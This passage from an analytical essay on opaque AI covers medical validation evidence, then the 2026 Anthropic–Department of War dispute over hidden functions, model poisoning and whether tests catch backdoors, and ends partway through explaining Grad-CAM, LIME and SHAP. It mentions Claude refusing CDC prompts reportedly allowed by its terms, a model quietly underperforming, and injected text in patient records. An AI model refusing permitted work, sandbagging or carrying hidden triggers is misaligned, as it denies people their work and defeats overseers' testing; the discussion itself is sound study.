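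London adds that doctors' everyday judgments are opaque too. A patient in the clinic often differs from the people in the trials, so the doctor adjusts for her age and other illnesses. The doctor may not be able to say which facts led to the decision, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important task" (quoted in Theunissen and Browning, 2022, *Putting explainable AI in context*).

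London's idea of validation requires much more than a good score on stored data. Regulators would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. Developers would test the system on data from varied settings, look for the point where it fails, and compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

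London also argues that the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low risk was right about who would die under normal hospital care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who should get that care. London worries that readable models encourage this kind of mistake, because people see a familiar factor in the model and assume it is a cause.

This explains well what went wrong, but it doesn't help much with finding the problem in time. A trial of the model's admission decisions could have revealed the error only after some asthmatics had gone home and got worse, whereas Caruana's colleagues found it by reading a rule.

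### What makes an algorithm reliable

London says what to test but not exactly when to trust a system. Philosophers have tried to fill this gap with computational reliabilism, which *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) developed for computer simulations. It builds on the older idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a child who counts two apples and two more is justified in believing there are four, even if she can't say why counting works.

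Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the idea to medical AI. Their example is a black box that calculates doses of chemotherapy. In their account, a reliable system has to satisfy this condition:

P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the system is unreliable but has been lucky)

Suppose the system has got ten doses right in a row. If it is right 99% of the time, the eleventh dose will very probably be right as well. A system that is right half the time would manage ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, and its eleventh dose would still be a coin toss. Staff need evidence that tells these two systems apart, which Durán and Jongsma call reliability indicators. They take over four from Durán and Formanek:

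- Verification and validation, meaning comparison with known solutions and with real data.
- Robustness analysis, which shows whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model.
- The record of successes and failures that similar methods have built up.
- The judgment of experts who know the field.

Durán and Jongsma also list transparency as an indicator. In one passage they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

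High accuracy alone isn't enough on this account. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the pictures. Durán still denies that anyone would be justified in believing its classification of a stranger, because crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no information about. In the later version of his theory, he therefore considers technical performance, but also whether a system fits established knowledge in its field and whether other people have tested it, debated it and repeated the results.

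That makes the theory more sensible but harder to apply. Durán admits he has no complete answer to how much each indicator should count, or what to do when two conflict. Two hospital committees could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence about the same model without either making a mistake.

Durán and Jongsma also accept that a reliable output doesn't settle what a doctor should do. If an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, one doctor may think it safer to give antibiotics at once, while another may think it safer to wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument compelling but focus their criticism on this gap between being justified in believing an output and being justified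 in acting on it. A trial can narrow the gap if it measures what happens when doctors act on the output.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best example of such a trial is MASAI, which tested AI in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

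The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next routine test. Many of these are cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results in The Lancet, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives these figures:

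| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of an aggressive type | 43 | 59 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI method was not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin, and it did. Many reports led instead with the 12% fall in interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that this fall was not statistically significant. With counts this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

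The gain at screening is more certain. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers (29%) while doing 44% less reading, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up in the next two years. Chance aside, the other 65 or so would have appeared later or never have caused the women problems. The panel thinks the benefit is probably real, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should show whether it is.

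The researchers could learn all this without knowing how the software arrived at its scores. But the trial tested the software together with radiologists, who read every image, and Gommers said it did not support replacing them. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the researchers also listed limits: the trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

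A newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to choose women with clear mammograms for an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among women the AI rated as high risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high in those who had the scan as in those who did not. This is strong evidence for scanning the women the AI picks out, but it doesn't show that a simpler way of choosing them would have done worse.

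### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Defenders of validation often compare AI to medicines. In *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023), Rozario and Čevora, who work for a consultancy, say they think AI should earn trust the way drugs do. New drugs go through a series of randomised trials and are monitored after release, and patients trust them even though nobody knows how some of them work. The MASAI researchers did something similar, first checking safety in 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

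But software, unlike a drug, may change after its trial. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. It did no better on interval cancers, at 44.5% against 45.0%. Version 2.1 is therefore probably at least as good as the version MASAI tested, but a hospital that buys it is using software that was not in the trial.

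This problem is worse for language models. The MASAI trial's interval-cancer results were published almost five years after the first woman enrolled. Companies may replace a language model every few months, so a trial that long would report on a model no longer sold.

Defenders can reply that a hospital could insist on keeping the version it tested. It could also test each new version overnight on thousands of stored cases and save full trials for major changes. No drug company can test a new compound on stored cases this way. Such testing works well for errors in the output, such as a missing allergy, but less well if the harm depends on how staff respond, for example if the new version writes so confidently that doctors stop opening the full record.

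Drugs and screening software also have narrower uses than language models. Screening software takes breast X-rays and returns a score, but a language model accepts any text. A hospital can follow London's advice and approve a model only for summarising records. Even then, its inputs will include scanned faxes, letters in other languages and notes pasted into the wrong file.

Nobody redesigns a tumour to resist a drug that has passed its trials, but someone who can get text into a patient's record can choose words that they hope will make a language model misbehave. Validation measures how often a system fails on ordinary cases, while an attacker needs to find only one attack that works. Validation itself offers no good defence against this, so defenders have to limit what the model can access.

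The lithium example also supports black boxes less than it seems to. Doctors may not know why lithium works, but they know which blood levels are toxic and test patients regularly to keep them below those levels. A hospital using a model would need an equivalent warning sign that appears before patients are harmed. Chan (2023) considers the lithium example in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* and still thinks doctors should use black boxes only for patients whose situation is dire, or when they can confirm the output themselves, as a writer does with a spellchecker.

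### When the patients or the data change

A system can pass its tests honestly and then fail because the cases it meets in use are different, which is called distribution shift. Its overall error rate is an average:

error rate = Σ (share of cases of each kind) × (error rate on that kind)

Suppose a system misreads 2% of sharp images and 30% of blurred ones. If 5% of the images in the laboratory are blurred, its error rate there is 3.4%. In a clinic where 40% are blurred, the same system's error rate is 13.2%.

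Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had a similar problem. According to Theunissen and Browning, its developers trained it on sharp, well-lit and perfectly centred photographs, and it reached an accuracy of about 90%, roughly the same as a person. Many photographs from real clinics were dim, blurred or off-centre. The software did worse on these or could not read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

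The right answer can also change from one place to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had done well in the United States. But when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best, according to Durán. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another.

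The best-known cautionary example is a sepsis alert made by Epic, the American health-records company. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it.

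Distribution shift could explain part of this drop. Epic had built the model on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and the Michigan patients came several years later from a hospital with its own mix of illnesses and record-keeping habits. But the result also depends on which scores are counted. When the Michigan team included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. Warnings that late are much less useful, because doctors may already be treating the sepsis.

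The Epic model was a form of logistic regression, the readable method that the pneumonia researchers had chosen in the 1990s. It was a black box to hospitals mainly because Epic kept its details private. If doctors had been able to read the formula, they could have questioned the variables in it, but someone would still have had to count the missed cases to find out how many patients with sepsis the model missed in Michigan.

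This case counts both for and against the Validation View, because external validation found the problem, but only after hospitals had been using the alert on real patients. The lesson for a hospital is to run any new model on its own patients and compare the outputs with what happens before showing them to staff. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* quotes the head of an Indian radiology AI company making the same point about MASAI. The executive says image quality in India varies so much between big-city centres and rural district hospitals that an AI system would need testing across the machines in use there.

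### Products already on sale

Many AI products reach hospitals with much less evidence than MASAI provided. In a 2024 Nature Medicine paper, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 of the 521 had been through a randomised trial. Manufacturers may have tested some of the 226 without publishing the results, but hospitals that haven't seen those results can't use them to judge the devices.

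In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been the subject of 182 recalls, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. A recall doesn't prove that the AI was at fault, since a device can fail because of a bad cable or an ordinary software bug. But problems that appear within months are often ones a proper trial could have found.

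These figures show that "validated" can mean very little in practice, though they don't refute London, who wanted prospective trials before deployment. Anyone who calls a black box acceptable because it has been validated should be able to say which patients it was tested on, what it was compared with and what the result was.

### Trials of language models

The strongest evidence for medical AI comes from reading images and spotting growths during colonoscopies, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Language models do more open-ended work. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in JAMA Network Open in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be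 due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating the joint performance of a person and an AI system as a reliability indicator in its own right. Goh's trial is a good reason to do so, because a hospital that had tested only the model would have expected a large benefit, while a test of doctors using it would have shown almost none.

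Some evidence also comes from real care. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reported on 39,849 visits to clinicians who worked with or without a language model that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the model. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ clearly between the groups, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result.

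Neither study tested summaries of long records. The hospital group with 10 million records could run its own trial by giving the summaries to randomly chosen clinics and comparing missed allergies, delayed referrals and staff hours with those at its other clinics.

### Whether people set machines a higher standard

Defenders of opaque AI often accuse their critics of a double standard. Patients accept a doctor's diagnosis even though nobody can inspect her brain. Durán and Jongsma report that the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues reject the assumptions that AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that people can effectively inspect human decisions. Doctors also use MRI scanners whose workings they couldn't fully explain, and remain responsible for how they use them.

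London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue actuarial methods, which often do better. These methods are statistical formulas, many of them simple enough to work out on paper. Their success is a reason to measure doctors' performance, but it supports Rudin's readable models at least as much as it supports black boxes.

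Critics answer that a doctor can give reasons when asked, and a colleague can challenge them. London replies that people often make up such reasons afterwards, and that several different explanations may fit the same decision. This is true, but even an invented reason can be useful if it can be checked. If a doctor says she refused a scan because the patient has a pacemaker, a colleague can check whether the patient has one.

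People also trust doctors because of the institutions behind them. Theunissen and Browning cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's point that a consent form reassures a patient before surgery only because she already trusts doctors' training, the licensing boards and the supervision by other doctors. They think AI developers should offer similar grounds for trust by explaining which patients the system is for, how they worked with its intended users, and who will check its accuracy over time. Many developers could do this today without making their models easier to understand.

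Hospitals that use the same model also share its blind spots, and asking the model again doesn't give them an independent second opinion. Doctors probably have different blind spots, so a second doctor may catch the first one's error. The model's mistakes may also be strange. An experienced doctor can guess where a tired junior colleague will slip up, but has less idea where a neural network will.

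So it is reasonable to hold machines to a somewhat higher standard, but that should mean requiring stronger evidence. Requiring a model to be explainable would protect nobody if the alternative is an overworked doctor who misses more cancers. Explanations can matter more when they are part of what people need. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions to withdraw treatment that doctors think is pointless, where disputes with families often arise because nobody has been open about the reasons. A more accurate forecast may do little to calm a family who can't find out what it is based on.

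### What two citizens' juries chose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that were asked how they would weigh accuracy against explanations. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, and each had 18 members, chosen from 451 applicants to resemble the English population. They spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four situations in which an AI system might make decisions: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and deciding how to deal with offenders.

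In each situation the jurors chose between three systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. The last was more accurate than any expert and explained nothing. They voted as follows:

| Situation | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
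|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were uncomfortable with fully automated decisions. But in the medical cases, the jurors thought that accuracy would save lives and that patients rarely ask how a doctor reached a stroke diagnosis. One juror said of the kidney case, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the other two cases, they wanted explanations so that a rejected applicant could improve, an offender could change, and people could spot bias in the data.

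The kidney vote is awkward for philosophers who think, as *“Just” accuracy?* argues, that patients are owed reasons especially when scarce treatment is being shared out. The jurors may have been thinking mainly of the patient who gets the kidney. Someone who has waited for years and been repeatedly passed over has more reason to want an explanation. One juror did worry that the data would favour people who were healthier to begin with.

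The vote also depended on how the organisers set up the choice. They told jurors that the unexplained system was the most accurate, so jurors didn't have to consider whether its accuracy would hold up in their local hospital. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supported stroke survivors. In the other cases they were recruiters and criminal justice experts, and no rejected applicant or defendant spoke. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in witnesses may have affected the votes.

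Even so, the results count against a single rule for every use. Most jurors would have accepted an unexplained model in a hospital if it was the most accurate, but 28 of the 36 would have given up some accuracy for an explanation when the state was deciding what to do with an offender.

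## The case that an unreadable model is a security risk to government

The citizens' juries considered systems that might be wrong or biased. A government also has to consider whether someone has tampered with a model. Research has shown that models can carry behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and nobody can search a large model's weights for such behaviour. So nobody can show that the model has no hidden function, and a government that uses it has to trust the company that trained it.

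A short calculation shows how much then depends on the supplier. Let p be the chance, before any testing, that a model has a hidden function, and let d be the chance that the tests would find one if it existed. If a clean model always passes, the chance that a model which has passed still has a hidden function is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency puts p, the probability that a model has a hidden function, at 1% for a supplier it trusts and 20% for one it doesn't. If its tests would catch half of all hidden functions, a pass lowers these probabilities to about 0.5% and 11%. If the tests would catch none, a pass leaves them unchanged, and the agency is still relying entirely on its prior view of the supplier. If people could read weights well enough to find 99% of hidden functions, and found none in the model, the probability would fall to about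 0.25% even for the distrusted supplier.

The fullest public test of this argument so far is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026). The Department of War vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to work on top secret projects, and Claude also passed FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic.

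That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

A second disagreement concerned an overseas military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about Claude's use in the operation. The public record doesn't include the question, so outsiders can't tell whether the executive doubted that the use was right or that Claude was capable of the task. Anthropic's chief executive,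 Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use a law for essential industries to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told his department to apply the label. He also said Anthropic would keep supplying the department for up to six months.

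### "A black box controlled by a hostile party"

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, set out the department's case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that using Claude would mean depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might conceal biases or backdoors. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that Claude might get worse as Anthropic fed it new data, and that a new version might contain a change the department had not approved and could not easily detect.

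Only the fear about new versions depends much on opacity. An engineer can find out whether a supplier has a connection to a customer's computers without understanding the model's weights. Anthropic gave detailed evidence that it had no such connection, and the government did not dispute it. According to the Northern District of California ruling, once Anthropic hands the model over to the department or its main contractor, it can't access the model, change it, shut it down or see what users type. Claude Gov does record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software that produces them can't affect the model. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", as Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

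The model's weights also stay the same once the department has installed it, no matter how long people use it. Anthropic can't patch the model the way a company patches ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, and the department decides whether to install it.

The government changed its argument in response. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he submitted another declaration, which discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now described the danger as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version with something harmful trained into it.

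Lin took this change as a sign that the department had settled on its conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards. That may be so, but the later argument was also better, because it no longer depended on a nonexistent connection.

### The rifle and the model

The government explained the argument most fully at a hearing before Lin on 30 July. According to Parloff's (2026) live notes in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow compared Claude with a rifle. The army can take a rifle apart and check that it was built to specification, but the Department of War can't do this with a model. It needs the latest models, and each new one gives the supplier another chance to add a restriction without disclosing it. The department therefore has to trust its suppliers to be open about what they have trained into their models.

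Lin asked whether this was different from buying drones, since any shipment might contain software that made the drones destroy themselves. Harlow answered that AI differed even from traditional software, because models are so large and opaque that the department can't inspect them in the same way.

Harlow was right that a model differs from a drone's software. Someone can find a hidden instruction in the drone's software, though it may take months and the manufacturer may refuse to hand over the code. Even having all of a model's weights wouldn't be enough to find one there.

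Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, largely accepted this but said it was true of every company that makes such models. He added that a real saboteur would have promised the department whatever it wanted and then sabotaged the model, rather than pick a public fight over usage restrictions.

This argument helps Anthropic but is awkward for the department. If a saboteur would promise anything, a supplier's promises are poor evidence that its model has not been sabotaged, even if the supplier accepted the department's terms without complaint.

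### What the department's tests could have found

The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model for security and performance before the department approves it. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

Lin noted that the administrative record, the documents on which the department said it had based its decision, contained no explanation of why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases. The government produced no evidence against Anthropic's claim that the tests were sufficient. It also did not claim to have found anything malicious when it audited the Anthropic technology it already had.

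This gap was surprising, since the whole argument depends on d, the chance that tests would find a hidden function. The government could have submitted research on functions that survive testing, or explained that prompts resembling real tasks might never include the phrase that triggers a hidden function. Because it did neither, its loss on this point is weak evidence of how well tests work. Lin decided only that the government had not shown the tests to be inadequate, without finding that they would catch a skilled saboteur.

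### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Lin ruled on one case in August. Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson ruled on the other in September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The laws look alike but differ in a few important words:

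| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won 2–1 on 25 September |

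In the case before Lin, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. That left the department's distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to treat it differently. Lin thought the law was about covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly stated and defended its restrictions. She wrote that many of the department's technology suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms.

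Lin also doubted that the department believed its own account. The day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first.

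The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April the three judges refused to suspend the ban while they considered the case. They weighed possible financial harm to one company against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

At oral argument in May, the two judges who later formed the majority raised the problem of opacity. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying there was still a concern "that the model is still unpredictable". Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

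### What role opacity played in the appeals court's decision

Katsas relied on three facts when he summarised the decision at the start of the D.C. Circuit opinion, and opacity was not among them. Anthropic admitted that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. And the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

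The main legal question was what "manipulate" means. The majority held that a company manipulates a product when it trains restrictions into it, whatever its motives. RedState quotes Katsas as writing that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", and that manipulation was a "certainty" rather than merely a risk. The majority relied on something Anthropic openly said it did, whereas the hidden-function argument concerns what a supplier might have done in secret.

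The majority's reading would apply just as well to software that anyone could read. The National Law Review points out that an ordinary software company might now count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or because it can send out updates. In her dissent, Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words before it in the law do. Under the broader reading, she warned, the government could label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction it disliked.

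Opacity still helps to explain why the department was so unsure. Anthropic had published the principles it trains Claude to follow, but nobody can work out from the weights exactly which requests Claude will refuse. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas accepting the worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" when the department expected it to. An engineer could read a rule written in code to see when a system would refuse, but the department could only test Claude in many situations and hope that the real one resembled them.

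The government's best example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from CDC staff even though, according to the government, Anthropic's terms allowed the work. A badly drawn restriction would produce refusals like these. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Lin found no sign that anyone there thought the restrictions were malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them. The refusals were also easy to notice, whereas a model that deliberately did a task slightly worse would be much harder to catch.

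The two courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its restrictions technically. Lin wrote that the two disputed limits were "purely contractual" and that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce contractual restrictions through training. Both can be right if Lin meant the models already installed on the department's systems, which Anthropic can't change, and Katsas meant future models, which Anthropic could train to refuse tasks such as guiding a weapon.

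Lin thought this difference in timing weakened the government's case, because the department could test a future model or decline to install it. The majority in Washington gave the department more freedom. According to the National Law Review, it accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company accused the majority of turning a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the September ruling stands until it does. Morse (2026), in *The D.C.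 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why the argument covers every supplier

If opacity makes Claude unsafe for the department, it makes rival models unsafe too. Yet when Hegseth met Anthropic in February, he said the department had many other suppliers to choose from, none of which had raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI's models are also opaque, and the department can't inspect their weights for hidden functions any better than it can inspect Claude's.

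In the formula, opacity lowers d for every supplier. That makes p, the chance that a supplier has planted something, more important, but it is no reason to think that p is higher for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The department needed separate evidence for that, and it pointed to the contract terms, the question about the overseas operation and Anthropic's statements to the press. These show that Anthropic openly disagreed with the department. They are weak evidence of secret sabotage, since a company planning it would have had good reason to stay quiet.

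The department could reply that it feared refusals, not treachery. A company with firm moral views about weapons seems more likely than its rivals to train those views into its models. That is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, and Lin accepted that the department was free to do so. The argument is also closer to what the appeals court decided. But it relies on Anthropic's stated views, not on Claude being unreadable.

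The government also weakened its own case for preferring companies that accept its terms. It told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped the label by signing. If Anthropic's signature would have given the department so little assurance, OpenAI's can't give it much more. A signed contract provides a legal remedy if the department discovers a breach, but it doesn't make breaches easier to detect.

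The department's limits on Claude did not closely follow the danger of hidden functions either. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the label under § 3252 would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A poisoned model could plant a flaw in that software. A possible defence is that people can read and test the finished code even though they can't read the model that wrote it. That distinction would be sensible if the contractors did check the code.

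### What trust in a supplier can and cannot replace

Governments have always had to trust some suppliers whose work they couldn't fully check, but they have ways to make that trust better informed. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it access to secret work, and by March 2026 they had also used Claude for about two years. The department had recorded no supply chain concerns about the company before that month. This kind of evidence is better than a supplier's word, and an agency can gather it without examining the model's internals.

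But even an honest supplier can't promise that its model has no hidden function. Anthropic can't read Claude's weights well enough to rule one out, and neither can OpenAI or Google for their models. An outsider might have planted poisoned documents in the training data, or a single employee might have tampered with the data. Lin also noted that language models can behave in ways their developers did not intend.

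So an agency should ask both whether a supplier would tamper with a model and whether it could tell if someone else had. The Pentagon's dispute was almost entirely about the first question. The answer to the second depends on how the company guards its training data, how many of its staff can change a model before release, and who checks their work. A company that is loyal to the government and accepts every contract term can still be bad at detecting tampering.

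The security risk from an unreadable model depends on what the agency uses it for. If a tax office ran a model on machines with no outside connection, even a badly compromised model could not send taxpayers' files to a stranger. Isolation would not reassure a commander who relies on a model to help intercept missiles, because a hidden function might make the model do nothing during an attack.

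## Whether explanation tools supply the missing understanding

An opaque model would worry a hospital or a defence department less if someone could explain its outputs. Researchers have built many tools that try to do this without changing the model. These tools produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method works out after the output and which may not match what the model did. The usual tools for images and tabular data are heat maps, LIME and SHAP. For language models, researchers have begun to interpret the numbers inside the network, and developers also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

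### How heat maps, LIME and SHAP work

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced an output. One widely used method, Grad-CAM, relies on the way image networks are built. Their later layers hold a stack of coarse grids, and each grid has high values wherever some pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for pneumonia, say, would rise if a grid's values rose slightly. It uses the answer as that grid's weight:

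map = positive part of (α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … )

The A's are the grids and the α's are their weights. Software then stretches the map over the X-ray. A doctor can see which area mattered, but not how the network interpreted it.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's insides. To explain one patient's risk score, it makes many slightly altered copies of her record and runs the black box on all of them. It then looks for a simple weighted sum, g, that gives similar answers, by minimising

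Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + (complexity of g)

Here f(z) is the black box's score for an altered copy z, and π(z) increases as z more closely resembles the real patient. For an image, LIME hides patches instead of altering entries. The result describes the black box only for records similar to this patient's, and another random set of copies may give a different result.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a black box puts the average patient's risk of complications after surgery at 10% and one patient's at 28%. She is 82, has kidney disease and has low blood oxygen. On its own, her age would add 4 points, her kidney disease 2 and her low oxygen 6. Age and kidney disease together add another 6. Whichever of those two enters the calculation later gets the credit for the extra 6, so SHAP averages over every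 possible order:

| Order | Age | Kidney disease | Low oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, kidney, oxygen | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Age, oxygen, kidney | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Kidney, age, oxygen | 10 | 2 | 6 |
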